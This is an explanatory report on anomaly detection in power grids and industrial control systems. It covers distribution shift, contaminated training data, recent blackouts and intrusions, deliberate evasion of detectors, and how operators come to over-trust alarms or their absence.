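Most of this evidence comes from water and gas. Solaiman's *NovASGrid* instead uses electricity data from household meters of the State Grid Corporation of China. The dataset labels some customers as thieves, and a supervised detector trained on those labels caught 42% of theft cases, with a precision of 36%. Theft was the known anomaly. To create unseen ones, Solaiman added artificial patterns to the records of normal customers, including slow drifts, spikes, bursts, reversed sequences, oscillations and outages. Some imitate faults, such as a drifting meter or equipment that gradually loses efficiency.

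Solaiman tried two detectors trained only on normal customers. The first flags records in sparse regions of the data, as a density model does. Its average recall on the unseen patterns was 20.5%, with a precision of 35.2%. Recall varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points.

The second was an LSTM detector that predicts each day's consumption from the previous seven days. With one threshold for all households, it missed gradual ramps and reversed sequences. Households with erratic consumption produce large prediction errors on ordinary days, which pushes the common threshold too high for steadier households. With a threshold fitted to each household, the detector flagged all five patterns tried on two example customers.

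Patterns that lasted many days were the easiest to detect. Short, isolated bursts were often missed because they resembled ordinary variation in a household's use. Solaiman added the patterns to only five customers' records and gives no overall recall for the forecasting detector, so only a few examples support the use of individual thresholds.

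## What happens when normal operation changes

A detector can also fail when the grid is healthy but no longer runs the way it did during training. Households may install solar panels, a utility may replace a cable with a radio link, or a data centre may open at the end of a lightly used line. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) lists new devices, locations, manufacturers, control processes and communication patterns among the causes of distribution shift. A detector trained on one system may therefore do badly on another, or on the same system after a rebuild.

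### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a detector forecasts the load on a substation, meaning the power its customers draw, from the outdoor temperature. In the training data, the temperature ranged from 0 to 30 °C and the load rose by 2 MW per degree, from 20 to 80 MW. Forecast errors on normal hours have a standard deviation of 4 MW, so the engineer sets the threshold at 12 MW. Normal operation can then change in three ways:

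- New inputs: readings fall outside the range of the training data. A heat wave brings a temperature of 38 °C, and the load rises to 96 MW.
- A new relation between inputs: each reading stays within its old range, but the readings no longer go together as they did. Rooftop solar panels cut the load at noon by 15 MW, so a 25 °C day brings 55 MW instead of 70 MW.
- A new meaning of normal: the same readings call for a different judgement. The substation's transformer has aged, and the utility lowers its limit from 100 to 65 MW. A load of 70 MW used to be harmless and is now an overload.

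Let a be the temperature and b the load. New inputs change the distribution p(a) or p(b), and a new relation between temperature and load changes p(b | a). A new meaning changes p(abnormal | a, b), the probability that a given pair of readings is abnormal, even if the readings are distributed as before. The table shows how each change can affect the detector.

| What is happening | Forecast (MW) | Reading (MW) | Result |
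|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave, everything healthy | 80 | 96 | False alarm |
| Heat wave, meter reads 16 MW low | 80 | 80 | Miss |
| Sunny noon with solar panels, everything healthy | 70 | 55 | False alarm |
| Sunny noon with solar panels, meter reads 15 MW high | 70 | 70 | Miss |
| 25 °C evening, transformer above its new limit | 70 | 70 | Miss |
| 25 °C evening, customers moved to another substation under a new weekly routine | 70 | 0 | False alarm |

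The forecast stops at 80 MW in the heat wave because the example assumes a random forest. A random forest averages loads from the training data, so it can't predict a load higher than the highest one in that data. A model that extended the straight line would have forecast the higher load in the heat wave, but not the change caused by the solar panels.

Software can compare recent readings with the training data and warn if the readings have shifted. This check could detect the effects of the heat wave and the solar panels. It would miss the lower transformer limit, which didn't change the readings, so someone has to tell whoever maintains the detector about the new limit.

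### How quieting false alarms creates misses

With the solar panels in place, the typical error at noon on a sunny day is 15 MW. If the standard deviation is still 4 MW, the detector raises a false alarm at about 77% of sunny noons. An operator tired of these false alarms could almost eliminate them by raising the threshold to 27 MW, three standard deviations above the new typical error.

But the new threshold also applies at night, when the panels produce nothing and the old forecast is still accurate. Raising the threshold to 27 MW cuts the chance that a meter reading 20 MW low at night will raise an alarm in any given hour from 98% to 4%. The operator's screen shows only that there are fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement.

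Adding solar output to the forecast's inputs would work better. The expected load at noon would fall to 55 MW, and the threshold could return to 12 MW. This takes more work than changing only the threshold, and someone must first find out why the alarms began.

### One detector for the network and the process

Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University ran into several of these problems while trying to build a single detector for both the messages in a control network and the physical process it controls. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, they wanted to avoid running several specialised detectors side by side, because each needs its own training data and tuning, and there is no settled way to combine their alarms.

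The first detector used process mining, which learns from a log of events which step normally follows which. In early tests, it found attacks on both the network and the process about as well as detectors that cover only one of them. But process mining works on labels, so a continuous reading such as a water level must first go into a bin such as "low", "medium" or "high".

Lenz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the bins and found that the best one depended on the score they used. Quantile binning, which puts an equal number of training readings in each bin, had a precision of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.77, but its recall rounded to zero. A program that never raised an alarm would have had about the same accuracy on the same data. Across four versions of the F-score, quantile binning scored between 0.00 and 0.66. As with other detector settings, finding the best bins required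 labelled attacks, which a new plant would not have.

Bins also make a detector sensitive to small changes in operation. Suppose "medium" runs from 600 to 700 mm, and operators raise a tank's working level from 680 to 730 mm. The label changes to "high", and the detector may raise a false alarm because the steps no longer follow the learned order. But a faulty sensor's reading could drift from 610 to 690 mm without changing its label.

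The team then tried a detector based on a large language model, which was meant to need no manual settings. They tested it on SWaT, the water treatment benchmark. Monitoring the whole plant at once took more than the 96 GB of graphics memory on their machine, so they gave the model one subprocess at a time. It raised alarms almost constantly, which made the real attacks impossible to pick out, except in one subprocess whose readings vary comparatively little.

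The researchers also couldn't tell why the model raised any particular alarm, so they couldn't separate true alarms from false ones. The experiment was exploratory and limited to what one machine could run, so a larger model might do better. The tested model's failure still resembles a common effect of distribution shift, in which a detector treats ordinary variation as abnormal.

Many detectors rely on the regular timing of industrial messages. In their last experiment, Lenz and colleagues simulated a control system and replaced its cables with a wireless channel, keeping everything else the same, including the physical process. The table gives the average time between messages on three links, with the standard deviation in brackets.

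| Link | Cable (ms) | Wireless, perfect conditions (ms) | Wireless, heavy disturbance (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 45.97 (1.47) |
| Second | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 45.97 (1.56) |
| Third | 100.00 (0.02) | 100 (0.12) | 100 (0.67) |

The average gaps between messages barely change, but disturbance makes the timing on the first link about four times as variable. A simple detection rule might flag any gap more than three standard deviations from the wired average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, this rule would flag about 45% of messages on the first link under disturbance, or roughly ten a second. On the third link, it would flag about 62% of messages even over a perfect wireless channel, because the wired timing varied so little that the rule leaves almost no room for variation.

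These alarm rates are calculated from the measured timings. The researchers did not run the detector and count its alarms, though they expect false alarms for the same reason. Widening the limits to suit a disturbed channel would prevent most false alarms, but the wider limits would also apply on clear days. On the wired link, a 3 ms delay in messages from a failing device would be eight standard deviations above normal, but limits of about 4.4 ms would not detect it.

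### The retraining dilemma

When normal operation changes, engineers can retrain the detector on recent data. Retraining a supervised detector requires collecting, cleaning and labelling new examples, which Wang describes as often impractical. A one-class detector needs no labels, so an engineer can retrain it every night. But the recent data may already contain a developing fault, which the detector could then learn to treat as normal.

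The transformer in the Z-score example averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and its detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average. One version of the detector keeps its original average and standard deviation, while another recalculates both every day from the previous 30 days.

If a new factory raises the transformer's normal temperature to 75 °C, the fixed version raises an alarm on about half of all readings for as long as the factory stays open. The updated version adapts within a month.

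Now suppose there is no factory, but a fault heats the transformer by an extra 0.2 °C every day. The fixed version's limit is 75 °C, which the typical temperature reaches after 75 days. The updated version's average also rises, staying about 3 °C below the typical temperature, so a typical reading is never more than 0.6 standard deviations above the average. After 200 days, the transformer is at 100 °C and the updated version's baseline for normal operation is 97 °C.

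Running both the fixed and updated versions of the detector doesn't help distinguish the factory from the fault, because the fixed version flags both and the updated one flags neither. Someone still has to find the cause of the higher temperature.

A study from Ontario Tech University measured how much abnormal data harms a detector that learns it as normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 one-class detectors on SWaT, first with clean data and then with contaminated data. This contamination can happen by accident, for example when a label is missing or someone merges two archives carelessly.

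The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take the SWaT records, 12% of them from attacks, and keep 44 measured values in each.
2. Train each detector on normal records only, and measure its F1 on separate test data.
3. Contaminate the training data in one of three ways: add attack records chosen at random, add the attack records closest to average normal operation, or add noise to some of the normal records.
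4. Repeat this with contaminated records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set.
5. Choose each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data, and test it on clean data.

Three random starts per combination gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. The table shows seven of the 11 detectors. The worst F1 is each detector's lowest three-start average across the 12 contaminated conditions.

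| Detector | How it scores a record | Misses, clean training | F1, clean training | Worst F1, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 seconds of readings | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparseness compared with its neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
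| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Error in reconstruction from a few linear combinations | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from other records | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Most of the detectors that did best with clean data were among the most fragile. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the training set cut the F1 score of nearest neighbours from 0.85 to about 0.34, and that of the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to about 0.44. Both autoencoders lost a lot of F1 even though the researchers had chosen their settings partly for performance under contamination.

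The scoring methods explain much of the difference. Nearest neighbours needs only five similar attack records in its training data to classify an attack as normal. Principal component analysis summarises the whole training set in a few combinations of readings, which a small share of unusual records hardly changes. Isolation forest was the most stable, but it missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data.

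Noise in the normal records made little difference, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one strength of random noise. This doesn't show that the detectors would tolerate a sensor that always errs in the same direction.

The researchers split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so seconds from the same attack could land in both the training pool and the test data. At the 1% level, roughly one in every 20 seconds of attack went into training as normal, and the detectors were then tested on other seconds of the same attacks. This resembles one form of the retraining dilemma, in which a fault begins before a detector is retrained and continues afterwards. It tests less directly whether one past fault in the archive would hide a different fault later.

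SWaT's attacks are also mostly abrupt, whereas the transformer fault develops over months. The study set the threshold using clean data, but a utility that unknowingly retrained on a fault would probably have the same fault in its threshold data. This difference may have made the detectors look better than they would in practice.

### Correcting for changes in the grid's state

The grid operator expects some changes, because it knows which lines are in service and roughly how much each plant is producing. Context-aware learning gives the detector that information. Park and Pandey (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Power Grids via Context-Agnostic Learning*, describe a method called GridCAL, which converts each power flow to the value it would have had under one fixed set of conditions. The detector then compares the converted values with one another and raises an alarm if any is too many standard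 deviations from its past average.

Suppose a line carries 100 MW under the reference conditions, and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 5 MW. Today it carries 150 MW, ten standard deviations too many. GridCAL makes two corrections:

1. It allows for changes in generation and demand. A plant is producing 50 MW more than in the reference case, and the grid model shows that 40% of any extra output from that plant flows along this line. Removing those 20 MW leaves 130 MW.
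2. It allows for known changes in the network. Operators have switched off a parallel line that carries 60 MW in the reference case, and half of its flow moves to this one. Removing those 30 MW leaves 100 MW.

The converted reading is normal, so there is no alarm. If the parallel line had tripped without the control system registering it, the second correction would not apply, and the remaining 30 MW would show the error. In the full method, the flow on the missing line is unknown, so GridCAL estimates it by finding the flows closest to the reference case that still fit the measurements.

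Park and Pandey tested GridCAL on a simulated Polish grid with 2,383 buses. They created 1,200 sets of readings over 20 network layouts, and in 20 of the sets they removed a line without giving the detector this information. Two older methods designed for power grids performed almost as well as GridCAL when demand was steady, but both raised many false alarms when demand varied more. With ten large shifts in demand or generation added, the version of GridCAL that made both corrections did better than the version that corrected only for network changes.

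If a large customer disconnects without warning and the demand data include the drop, GridCAL's first correction removes the effect of that drop from every line. GridCAL then finds that the flows fit the demand, so another alarm has to report the disconnection. The corrections are also linear approximations, which become less accurate as the grid moves away from the reference conditions. Park and Pandey suggest updating the reference when that happens, which requires someone to decide when a change is permanent.

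Domain adaptation applies when a utility has labelled attacks from an old system but only unlabelled data from a new one. Wang's method first reduces both datasets to the same number of features and sorts the records in each into groups. It then matches each group in the new data to the most similar group in the old data, and learns a transformation that brings matched records closer together. A classifier trained on the transformed old data then labels the new data.

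Wang tested this on a gas pipeline and a water tank, with a different type of attack in each. In one test, the classifier learned from denial-of-service attacks on the pipeline and had to detect false readings from the tank. Across four such tests, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.29 to 0.55 for five ordinary classifiers. The gap in F1 was wider, at 0.80 to 0.86 compared with 0.02 to 0.51.

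The ordinary classifiers could not adapt, so these results show that adaptation helps, but not that this method is better than other kinds of adaptation. Neither system was a power grid. The matching step also brings back the retraining dilemma, because if the unlabelled data contain a fault that resembles a normal group from the old system, the method may match the two and label the fault as normal.

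### Data centres that disconnect together

Power grids have recently experienced conditions that would test any of these remedies. At about 19:00 on July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried several times from each end to put the line back into service, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one properly within 66 milliseconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the grid still lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, a loss its operators had not anticipated.

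The data centres had switched themselves to backup power. Many use a control scheme that counts voltage dips and typically disconnects after three within a minute. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off and stayed off for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above nominal. To lower the voltage, operators switched off equipment that supports it.

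Recorders captured all six dips, and the demand, frequency and voltage data clearly showed the loss. A SCADA point read every 4 seconds would have had less than a 2% chance of catching any given dip, so finding the cause required faster instruments. But the operators did not know the customers' control settings, which no grid measurement contains.

Something similar happened on February 17, 2025, and a larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, places all three in the area served by the utility Dominion, where Northern Virginia has a dense cluster of data centres. The most recent one removed about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss PJM has seen. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents the sequence alongside Dominion's preliminary findings:

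| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | A damaged 230 kV line disconnects, recloses and disconnects again |
| 07:56:15 | Operators receive abnormal voltage alarms |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |

The voltage alarms came 18 seconds before the first large loss, which gave operators very little time to use them. That loss pushed the voltage up, which caused the second one about a minute later. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

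These events are examples of a change in what counts as normal operation. A short circuit that the protection system clears within a tenth of a second used to be routine. In an area full of data centres, the same few voltage dips can now precede the loss of thousands of megawatts of demand. NERC notes that grids had not historically lost so much demand at once after a fault, so a detector's older training records would include many cleared faults but almost none with this outcome.

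On May 4, 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued an alert to grid companies. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions that companies must report on but need not carry out. An earlier survey had found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

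The actions include equipping these sites with fault recorders that record continuously at low resolution and, when triggered, at high resolution, and collecting models of how each site reacts to disturbances, which can include its behaviour while power on the grid oscillates. The alert does not describe any oscillation caused by data centres.

NERC also wants a new study when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to training AI models. The site's pattern of demand may change even though the building and meter stay the same. Engineers notified of the change could check their detectors before false alarms began.

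### Warning signs before the Iberian blackout

Operators in Spain and Portugal noticed some of the instability before the blackout of April 28, 2025, and responded to it. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal and had a 1.6-second cycle. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, power swung across continental Europe in a 4.8-second cycle. PMUs could resolve both oscillations, which were too fast for SCADA readings taken every 4 seconds.

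*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (REE), reports an earlier sign. Control-centre algorithms identified a small oscillation at 10:30 in PMU data, which had no effect on the system. This finding appears in a review of the whole day, so the algorithms may not have alerted anyone at the time.

Operators damped the later oscillations, partly by reducing exports to France, but ENTSO-E found that this also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. The voltage was still within the permitted range. However, Spain allows up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left only a small margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect. An alarm set at the legal limit could therefore not have sounded until generators were about to trip.

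The grid's automatic defences had a similar gap. As the frequency fell, they disconnected customers to restore the balance between generation and demand. ENTSO-E concluded that this could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. Engineers had designed the defences for a different kind of emergency, and ENTSO-E now recommends updating them to handle fast voltage changes.

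Some of the lost generation was also hard to observe. Household solar panels disconnected as the voltage rose, and ENTSO-E had to estimate the loss from units smaller than 1 MW. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and calls for better monitoring of the system's behaviour and more data exchange between companies. Neither this investigation nor the American ones identified a machine-learning detector as a cause.

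The individual warning signs were less novel than the blackout. According to Enlit, an energy trade publisher, a Spanish government report lists voltage fluctuations on January 31, March 19, April 22 and April 24, and says that oscillations of similar size had occurred in 2024. Because none of those days ended in a blackout, an engineer who retrained a one-class detector on April 25 would have had good reason to label them all as normal.

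## Deliberate deception of detectors

An intruder can find out how a utility monitors a site and change plans accordingly, whereas a cracked insulator fails the same way however it is monitored. Published research has shown that people can deliberately deceive industrial machine-learning detectors. A utility that worries about intruders therefore needs to know more than how often its detector misses a typical fault.

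### Average and worst-case performance

A detector's average miss rate depends on which events occur. If pᵢ is the share of events that are of kind i, and mᵢ is the chance that the detector misses that kind, then:

average miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

Suppose a detector always catches 90 of 100 kinds of event and always misses the other ten. If all kinds are equally common, it misses 10% of events. Weather, wear and accidents determine how common each kind of fault is, so a utility can estimate these frequencies from its records.

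An intruder chooses what kind of event to cause, and how often the same detector misses the intrusion depends on that choice. An intruder who chose at random would go unnoticed 10% of the time, as a fault would. One who half the time chose a kind the detector misses, and otherwise chose at random, would go unnoticed 55% of the time, and one who always chose such a kind would never raise an alarm.

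A detector's good record at catching faults is weak evidence of how well it protects against intruders, because the record doesn't show how much an intruder could do using only the few kinds of event the detector misses.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes knowledge and access that many intruders lack. A utility that planned only for it might neglect the ordinary faults that occur every week, for which the average miss rate is still the right measure.

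### How much harm could go unnoticed

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) covers detectors that compare readings and commands with a model of the physical process, and proposes a measure for the worst case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the survey, which does not necessarily reflect NIST's views.

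The attacks that researchers choose to include in a test can determine the detection rate. On a water treatment testbed, the survey team found that random attacks would have given a detection rate of 100%, while three attacks planned with knowledge of the detector would have given 0%. Random false readings resemble sensor failures, which engineers have studied for more than 40 years, so detecting them is little evidence that a system is protected against an intruder.

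The proposed measure instead compares the worst harm that could go unnoticed with the average time between false alarms. To apply it, an engineer would:

1. Choose a quantity that matters, such as the flow on a line, and a period of time.
2. Set a threshold, run the detector on normal data, and divide the length of the run by the number of false alarms.
3. Find the largest gap between the true and reported values that could build up over the period without an alarm, assuming an intruder who knows exactly how the detector works.
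4. Repeat this for other thresholds, and compare detectors that raise false alarms equally often.

Time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector checks once a second, but only about every six weeks if it checks once an hour.

In this hypothetical example, a line has a limit of 100 MW, and operators keep the reported flow at or below 85 MW, leaving a 15 MW margin. In an ordinary test, detector A catches 99% of sample attacks and detector B catches 95%.

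| Average time between false alarms | Largest unnoticed error, detector A (MW) | Largest unnoticed error, detector B (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 6 |
| One week | 20 | 9 |
| One month | 35 | 12 |

If operators accept one false alarm a week, detector A could fail to raise an alarm when the screen shows 85 MW and the line carries 105 MW. With the same reading on the screen, detector B would raise an alarm if the true flow exceeded 94 MW. B is safer, although its detection rate is lower. The limit on unnoticed error also applies when a meter drifts by accident, so the utility does not need to know the cause of the error.

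Urbina and colleagues used this measure to compare two kinds of test on a tank in the testbed. One checked each reading separately, and could prevent an unnoticed overflow only with a threshold so low that it raised many false alarms. The other added up errors over time, as GeCo does, and prevented one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That rate would mean eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The estimate is rough because the team counted false alarms over only eight hours, long enough for about three at that rate.

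The measure may understate the worst case, because the researchers tried several strategies for an intruder and used the most harmful one they found. It also captures harm only indirectly, since a 12 MW error in a reading matters far more on a line near its limit than on an idle one. If an intruder controls every measurement that the model uses, the errors may leave no residual, so the detector doesn't limit their size. A utility that claims a limit on these errors should therefore state which devices it assumes are trustworthy.

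### How the Polish intrusions came to light

On December 29, 2025, intruders attacked several energy sites in Poland. Reports from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity response teams, show that the victims learned of the attacks in different ways.

At a large combined heat and power plant, the intruder launched a program designed to destroy data. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the antivirus software did not detect it. A separate security program stopped it using canary files, which trigger an alarm when their contents start to change. By then the destructive program was already running on more than 100 machines. Unlike a fault, the intruder could adapt after the first alarm, and tried again that day with a slightly modified version, which also failed.

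Suspicious activity had appeared earlier, in records from March to July 2025, and the plant's security software had detected what was probably an attempt to steal login details. Investigators could not fully confirm that the same intruder was responsible in both periods.

At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with their distribution operators but kept generating. Although the loss of communication was obvious, a detector that monitored only the farms' effect on the grid's power flows would have had nothing to flag.

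The attack on a smaller heat and power plant was harder to recognise. At about 7:00 that morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that maintenance was under way, so the company assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated the event as a possible intrusion, and further analysis confirmed that it was one. Network records showed that the intruder had been exploring the plant's systems since December 18.

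An alarm alone would not have explained why the turbine stopped, and everyone already knew that it had. The evidence for the right explanation came from events at other companies. CERT Polska concludes that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents.

Reporting and investigating every odd failure takes time, but an investigation can be worthwhile even if an intrusion is unlikely. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* (2026) weighs the consequences of mistaking one cause for another. Suppose an investigation costs €20,000 and would prevent a €2 million loss if there is an intruder. It is then worthwhile if the chance of an intrusion is above 1%.

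### Independent measurements

A measurement is independent if an intruder who falsifies the main reading does not also control that measurement. Urbina and colleagues analyse a control loop made up of a sensor, a controller that decides what to do, and an actuator, such as a valve or breaker, that does it. If any two are trustworthy, a monitor placed close to the equipment can detect an attack on the third. If only the controller or only the actuator is trustworthy, an attack on the other two parts could go unnoticed.

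A monitor in the control centre is easier to install, but it receives readings through the controllers and so relies on them to report accurately. Monitoring closer to the equipment takes more work. On the testbed, the researchers first had to decode the values sent there, which were in an unpublished format without standard units.

Each stage of the testbed had a backup controller in case the main one broke down, but the backups neither prevented nor detected the team's attacks. A backup controller provides no independent check if it receives the same false reading as the main one.

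Comparing existing readings costs less than adding sensors. The survey team also collected data from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They report that models of how several signals vary together performed better than models of each signal alone. If an intruder makes one controller report false values, related readings from another may contradict them, but the comparison fails if the intruder controls both.

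### Physical limits outside the detector

Some protection works even if the detector is deceived. The testbed had a drain for water from an overflowing tank, which needs no sensor reading or alarm to work. On the grid, a relay with its own sensor can disconnect an overloaded line even if the operators' screens are wrong. Contingency planning also helps, because a grid that can withstand the loss of any one line can do so whether a storm or an intruder caused it. However, an intruder might disconnect several lines at once, which the usual plans may not cover.

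A limit protects against deception only if the intruder can't change it or falsify the reading checked against it. Software that predicts whether a tank will overflow is useful, but if it uses the same level sensor as the detector, one false reading can make both wrong. Keeping a relay's settings off the network removes one way to change them, but an engineer must then go to the substation for every legitimate change.

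Limits can also cause harm when triggered. During the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected as the voltage rose, which protected the equipment but worsened the shortage of power. The evidence for limits outside the detector comes mainly from engineering reasoning, not from measurements of how many attacks they stop. Engineers therefore need to test how the limits interact and leave enough margin that a harmless disturbance doesn't trigger them.

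### Protected training data

A utility must protect the data that defines normal operation as well as the live readings. Ozbek and colleagues' experiments showed that a small share of attack records in the training data can badly damage some detectors. Such records might get in without any attempt to alter a dataset. Suspicious activity continued for months at the large Polish plant, so a one-class detector retrained on the plant's network records that summer could have learned some of it as normal.

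Sensible precautions follow from this risk, although their effect on intrusions in service is unmeasured:

- Keep a read-only copy of the training data, with a record of who approved each addition.
- Hold new data back for a while before training on it, so that investigators have time to find problems.
- Before replacing a detector, test the new version on a separate set of known faults and attacks that the retraining process cannot change.

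Holding new data back from training for three months prolongs false alarms after a harmless change by three months, and it would not exclude data from an intrusion that goes undiscovered for six months. The test set also needs updating, because old faults may no longer represent the grid. A more stable detector reduces the damage from contaminated data, but it may miss more attacks even when its training data are clean.

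Operators also need to protect records of an attack. At the smaller Polish plant, staff reset the affected controllers and restored their programs from backups. CERT Polska reports that this shortened the outage but also deleted the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska recommends collecting logs centrally where the equipment allows. Copies on another system would survive a reset, and engineers could later use them to remove the intrusion from the training data.

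### Several unlike detectors

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, each checks one window a minute, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what operators can expect from each way of combining them.

| Arrangement | Real anomalies missed | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 14 |
| Alarm if either detector flags a window | 1% | 29 |
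| Alarm only if both flag it | 19% | 0.14 |

Two detectors that use the same readings or training data often make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of anomalies and their misses coincide completely, using both still misses 10%. An intruder may look for an action that both miss, so multiplying their average miss rates doesn't reliably predict how often the pair will miss an attack. It is more useful to combine detectors that fail for different reasons, such as one that monitors network traffic and another that checks power flows with separate meters.

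In a real intrusion at the large Polish plant, for example, antivirus software examined the program and missed it, but canary files revealed the damage it was starting to do. One incident is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and canary files would not reveal a false voltage reading. Running many detectors also adds up their false alarms, as combining Wolsing's nine detectors showed.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

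Attackers' growing use of AI makes a detector's past record a less reliable guide to its future performance. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. The NCSC said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that established good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

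The NCSC also found these attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might emphasize stealth more. A detector could perform very well against the attacks of 2026 and much worse against later ones. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in older technology across critical infrastructure, on a large scale.

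On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau named no victims, so the warning is not evidence that anyone deceived a grid detector.

The FBI wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen login details and isolating affected systems, to run automatically because AI agents act faster than people (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Staff would review the actions afterwards. Isolating an office computer after a false alarm interrupts someone's work for an hour, but isolating a control-room server could leave operators without readings or alarms. A utility would need to decide in advance which systems it can isolate automatically, and test whether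 operators can run the grid without them.

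## How operators rely on alarms and on silence

In a control room, an alarm has no effect until an operator believes it and acts. When there is no alarm, operators still have to decide whether to keep looking for trouble. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean taking no precautions because there is no alarm. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm "as a true reflection of the state of the world".

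Operators can make mistakes by relying on an alarm or on the absence of one. If a detector wrongly reports an overloaded line and an operator shifts power away from it without checking the meters, the operator has made a commission error. An operator who misses a real overload because the detector stayed silent has made an omission error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system or its silence over other evidence, can cause either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

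### Too many alarms and too few

Repeated false alarms weaken compliance. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to miss few critical events, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then trust the alarms less, respond more slowly and ignore more of them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the earlier example, about one alarm in 480 was real, so an operator who ignored every alarm would almost always be right.

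Many experiments have found that false alarms harm trust and performance more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cautions that most of these experiments used signals that people also found hard to detect. When both kinds of mistake were easy to see, they harmed trust about equally. In a control room, operators discover a false alarm as soon as they check it, but they may never discover a miss, and then they have no reason to trust the detector less.

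A detector that rarely raises false alarms can cause complacency, in which people check an automated system less often than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, but they still detected fewer errors than people working without an aid.

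Part of the difficulty is that nobody can concentrate for hours on a screen where almost nothing happens. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they would for an operator arranging repairs by phone during a storm.

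Over time, operators may also lose situational awareness, their up-to-date understanding of what the grid is doing and what could happen next. *Ironies of automation* (1983) argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines (summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, 2026). An operator who no longer follows the flows on each line may not recognise when one is unusual for the time of day.

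### What a quiet screen is worth

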